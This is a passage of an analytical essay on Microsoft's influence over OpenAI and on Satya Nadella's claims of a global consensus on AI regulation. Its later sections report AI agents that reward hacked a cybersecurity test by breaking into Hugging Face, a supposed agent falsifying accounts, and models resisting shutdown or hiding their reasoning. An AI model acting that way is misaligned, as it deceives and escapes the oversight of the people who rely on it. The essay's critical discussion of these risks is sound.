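Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By 22 May he had asked for permission to appeal before the trial court dealt with his remaining claims, which include antitrust claims against OpenAI, and OpenAI had opposed the request. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal might be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer.

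### The observer role and the regulators

Microsoft gave up its observer role in July 2024, about seven months after getting it. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer needed. Antitrust was probably another reason, since the British and American reviews were still open. Microsoft could already learn most of what a non-voting observer would hear through its embedded staff and its regular contact with OpenAI's managers, but the role was an obvious thing for regulators to ask about.

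In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the European Commission could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of the company. The Commission continued to examine whether exclusive terms in the companies' contracts harmed competitors.

Under UK law, the CMA distinguishes three levels of power over a company. The highest is legal control, which comes from a controlling stake. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means the company's strategy and its behaviour in the market. The CMA can examine a deal when one company first acquires any of these powers over another, or when it moves up from one level to the next.

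Microsoft admitted during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. Too much time had passed for the regulator to review how Microsoft gained that influence, so it could only consider whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. In March 2025 the regulator decided that Microsoft had not, although Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims.

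Nadella's statement in Davos, "we definitely don't have control", was therefore consistent with the regulator's later finding, but it was incomplete because Microsoft had considerable influence short of control. The regulator was also judging the partnership as it stood in 2025. It gave particular weight to changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing, some of them only weeks old. It did not decide whether Microsoft had control in January 2024, before those changes, or whether the partnership harmed competition.

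Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, as quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The regulator had been collecting documents since December 2023, so the one-day formal inquiry, from 4 to 5 March, is weak evidence of a rushed decision. The long delay is a better ground for criticism, because it gave Microsoft and OpenAI 15 months to change the arrangement under investigation.

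In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published a report in January 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. They described how investors had obtained rights to be consulted and some control rights, and warned that such deals could make it costly for developers to change suppliers and give cloud companies sensitive information. The report did not find that Microsoft had broken the law. The FTC also submitted a court filing on antitrust law in Musk's case, and two commissioners added their own views to it in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

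### Votes or dependence

Much of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Nadella was right if it means votes, as the contracts prove. If it means that OpenAI could not defy Microsoft without serious harm to itself, the answer depends on the consequences of defiance, which varied. OpenAI could sell products that competed with Microsoft's and find other investors, but it had much less freedom over computing before 2025. In November 2023 its directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out.

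That week is the best test of the critics' argument because it is the clearest known case in which the directors' judgment about the mission conflicted with Microsoft's interests. It is also difficult to interpret, because the employees wanted Altman back for their own reasons and the directors had explained themselves badly. Showing that Microsoft's offer was decisive would require evidence that, without it, a large share of the staff would have stayed or the directors would have held out. Messages between employees from before the offer would help with the first question. Testimony from D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the new board, would help with the second.

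The most useful evidence about the ordinary running of OpenAI is probably in the passages that the British regulator removed. They concern requests that OpenAI made to Microsoft and pressure that Microsoft could apply. If OpenAI regularly dropped plans because Microsoft refused its consent, then "material influence" is too mild a term for what Microsoft had. If OpenAI usually went ahead or negotiated a compromise, Microsoft was a powerful supplier and investor, but OpenAI was still making its own decisions.

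## Whether governments were agreeing on rules for AI

On the Forum's own stage that afternoon, Klaus Schwab asked Nadella whether the world could regulate AI through an international body, as it had tried to do for climate and energy. Nadella answered that global norms were "very desirable", because without them AI would be hard to contain and rules hard to enforce. He then said a "broad consensus" was already emerging, according to the Forum's machine-generated transcript.

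Nadella described a consensus on two rules. The first was that companies should evaluate foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that companies adapt to many uses, before launching them. Companies should also add guardrails and carry out red teaming, which means trying to make the model fail or do harm before others can. The second was that regulation should be based on risk, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. Nadella wanted to rely on each sector's existing rules, so that health care regulation would cover AI in hospitals and financial regulation would cover AI in banks.

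His evidence came mostly from his own conversations. He said people in the capitals he visited were "all essentially talking around the same set of solutions". He also said that the safety work OpenAI and Microsoft did before releasing GPT-4 was becoming normal for all foundation models.

*Davos*, an article by Murphy in The National, wrongly reported that Nadella backed "the creation of a global agency" to oversee AI regulation. Schwab had asked about such a body, but in the transcript Nadella replies, "I don't know whether there's a new agency". He supported global norms and left open who should enforce them.

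### The control problem

Schwab also asked whether governments should regulate the models or their applications. Nadella wanted both. He thought rules on applications and on the spread of information could deal with present dangers, such as election deepfakes and bioterrorism. But he also raised the "control problem", the possibility that people lose control of a technology that improves itself. To prevent that, he said, safety measures and regulation had to be in place "before anybody uses lots of compute to produce something".

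This third demand goes further than testing before launch. By the time a company is ready to launch a model, it has already trained it and probably used it internally, which is too late if the danger comes from a system that improves itself during development. Nadella did not include this demand in the consensus, and he didn't explain who would decide whether the safety measures were good enough. He had already raised the worry a year earlier, when he told CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem", as Fortune (2023) reported.

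Still, when Schwab asked whether politicians understood AI well enough to regulate it, Nadella replied that "nothing can outstrip our ability to govern it". He argued that AI was the easiest technology in 70 years of computing, because computers could now understand people and people no longer had to learn how to use computers. This is a weak argument, because a chatbot can be easy to use even if its developers cannot predict what it will do.

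### The case for consensus in January 2024

Nadella had good reason to think that governments were moving in the same direction. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the US government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their red teaming. Two days later the UK opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In December EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, a law covering both models and their uses.

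China already had binding rules, which since August 2023 had required a security assessment from companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Schwab said that the Chinese premier had committed at Davos that morning to a global approach to regulation. Nadella was more cautious, saying only that China cared about safety "a bit".

Before Nadella made his claim, Schwab had pointed out that Europe and the United States already had different approaches, which he thought would make global regulation very difficult. Nadella did not really answer him. The Bletchley Declaration had included a similar reservation, that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

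In January 2024 the major governments used similar terms for AI regulation and agreed on some general principles, but they had few binding rules in common. The American rules rested on an executive order that the next president could cancel. Whether this amounted to a consensus depends on how much agreement is required. Governments can all use the term "risk-based" and still disagree about which uses are risky, or accept that companies should test dangerous models without making any company do it. Binding rules require them to decide who must act, what counts as compliance and what happens to a company that refuses.

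Nadella's two rules would also have placed little burden on Microsoft. In July 2023 the company had already promised the White House that outside experts would red team, before release, any new and highly capable foundation model it trained itself (Microsoft, 2023). For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to OpenAI's own test results. The second rule would leave much of the responsibility with the hospitals and banks that used AI. This may help explain why Nadella heard agreement in the capitals, though it does not make his account false.

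### Testing before launch

Sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the first rule when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying their most advanced models and, where appropriate, before training them. Each company also promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

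These promises were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds, but they were more precise than what Nadella had described in Davos, and they covered training as well as launch. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows how the company put them into practice. Microsoft tracks a list of high-risk capabilities, models how each could lead to harm, and uses those risk models to guide its red teaming and evaluations. The list covers only risks that threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

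The EU turned the principle into law with the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), and reduce the risks it finds. These duties took effect in August 2025.

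The United States, by contrast, loosened its federal rules. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the federal requirement to report red teaming results. Three days later he signed a new order to remove what he considered barriers to American leadership in AI. California partly filled the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

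If Nadella meant that testing before launch was becoming normal among leading companies, he was largely right. Letzing read his first rule in roughly this way, as a call for "careful internal scrutiny" by developers. As a statement about governments, his claim has held up poorly. A year after he made it, the United States, where most of the leading developers were based, had dropped its only federal requirement of this kind. China's security assessments were binding but mostly concerned politically sensitive content, so they are weak evidence of agreement on the dangers that worried the Bletchley signatories.

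Nadella's demand for regulation before large training runs has had less success. Biden's order and the AI Act both used computing power to decide which models needed attention, which suggests that regulators shared his reasoning. But neither made companies get permission before training. Biden's order required reports, and the AI Act requires a notification and continuing work on risk.

### Rules for each use

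Nearly every government could accept "risk-based" regulation, because the term doesn't specify what the rules should be. Nadella used it to mean applying each sector's existing rules to AI. This was close to the British approach, set out in a March 2023 white paper, of asking existing regulators to apply a common set of principles. It also fitted the United States, where agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already regulated some medical software that used AI.

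The EU chose a general law, the AI Act. It bans some uses, such as most systems for scoring people on their social behaviour, and lists others as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, on top of any rules for their sector. For products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices, the EU tied the new requirements to the existing procedures. The rules for a hospital's AI might therefore resemble what Nadella proposed, but he did not propose rules like those for hiring software.

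The difference matters most where no sector regulator is clearly responsible, as with Nadella's example of a present danger, a deepfake meant to mislead voters. Applying health care rules to health care AI does not help with a fake video that anyone can make and post.

The EU has since had trouble applying its rules on time. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. A delay would temporarily bring European practice closer to American practice, but only by reducing companies' duties, so it isn't evidence that the two sides agree on what those duties should be.

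Even so, a law in one place can influence companies everywhere. Microsoft rewrote its code of conduct for customers of its AI services partly to fit emerging laws such as the AI Act. Its internal standard has also moved towards the structure Nadella described in Davos. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the standard now sets separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, and adds safeguards for riskier uses. If the rules do converge, multinational companies may contribute more than governments, by using one set of procedures in all their markets.

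### Agreements between governments

Governments soon split openly at the summits that began at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement in Paris calling for AI to be inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and the UK refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government instead said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

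The Paris statement was a poor test of Nadella's claim, though the refusals to sign it are often taken as the end of the Bletchley consensus. The statement was non-binding, and much of it concerned access, jobs and energy use, so a government could decline to sign and still believe in testing models. Trump's repeal of Biden's order is better evidence, because it removed an actual requirement.

Some governments did negotiate a binding text. The United States, the UK and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI when it opened for signature in September 2024. The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it contains nothing as specific as Nadella's first rule. Signing it does not bind a country to carry it out, and countries that ratify it can decide for themselves how to deal with risks from private companies.

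Axios reported in September 2026 that China and the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. This may matter more in a crisis than a declaration with dozens of signatures. But the two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on how companies should prevent them.

Bloomberg reported that on 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His concern about AI would have fitted easily into the conversations Nadella described in 2024, but his opposition to regulation rules out most of what would turn a shared concern into a shared rule. Nearly three years after Davos, governments still used much of the same language about AI, but agreed less on binding rules than Nadella's optimism had suggested.

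### Nadella on pacing and evaluators

By September 2026 the industry was debating whether to slow AI development, a more drastic step than testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis had already supported a slowdown when Nadella responded, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026).

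In his response, posted on X on 13 September, Nadella wrote that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and was under human control. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* quotes him as welcoming the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", meaning the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also welcomed "embedded evaluators", outside testers who would work inside AI companies. But he insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control the technology, and called for broad representation of countries, companies and academics.

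In the post, Nadella was more specific than he had been in Davos about how outsiders might check a developer's work, but he did not commit Microsoft to slowing down or say what a developer would have to show before going faster. Much of the post also suited Microsoft's business. He wanted open and closed models to coexist and companies to keep control of their own knowledge, which would favour a cloud provider that sells access to many models.

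The next day, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models and asked for public comment (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. These prohibitions respond directly to the control problem, but writing them is easier than training a model to obey them. The code also does not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft sells alongside its own.

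Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, asked in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them, and wrote that "we simply don't know what might emerge". That is hard to reconcile with Nadella's assurance to Schwab that nothing could outstrip our ability to govern it.

### Safety failures as software bugs

Nadella explained his thinking at greater length on the *All-In* podcast two days after his post. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) is a Chinese translation of the interview. Nadella compared the decision to slow down to a lesson he learned as a young engineer. If a database has a bug that loses customers' data, its developers have to fix it before they ship anything else. He suspected that the leading AI companies had found "showstopper" bugs of this kind, and thought it sensible for them to pause.

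Nadella's main example was a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As he understood it, the agents were taking a test of their cybersecurity skills and found that they could score well by hacking. He distinguished ordinary engineering mistakes, such as badly configured containers, leaked passwords for software services and a lack of monitoring, from reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He admitted that scientists did not yet fully understand reward hacking.

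He thought the same thing could happen inside an ordinary company. An agent told to improve a firm's working capital might falsify the accounts, which would make it a new kind of insider threat. He proposed containing agents, monitoring them constantly, keeping a full record of what each one did, and having them tested independently. He also wanted the testers' access to be open to scrutiny, so that they could not collude with the developers.

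Nadella treated reward hacking as a new scientific problem, so his answers do not go as far as 林's summary that AI safety problems are just ordinary bugs. Comparing these problems to bugs is useful because it gives a company a familiar reason to delay a product before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is. It also puts the burden on the developer, who would not normally ship a database known to lose data.

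The comparison breaks down when engineers have to fix the bug. A database developer knows what correct behaviour looks like and can usually check that a repair has worked. With reward hacking, developers may not know why the model cheated, and training it not to cheat may only teach it to cheat in ways they don't notice. Deciding when it is safe to start again is therefore harder than stopping, and the developer has a commercial reason to restart early.

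Nadella's later proposals partly addressed this. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that in October he called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI and said that businesses using it should not simply trust model makers' assurances. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on 18 November, he argued for banning models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said that if alignment failed, "we are in a world of hurt" (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*).

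Such a ban would require a government to define readable reasoning, inspect models and punish companies that broke the rule. Even readable reasoning may not be honest, because a model can write an acceptable explanation that leaves out what led to its answer. Nadella had described a consensus but was now asking for a restriction that no consensus yet supported. Trump gave his speech against robust regulation the following day.
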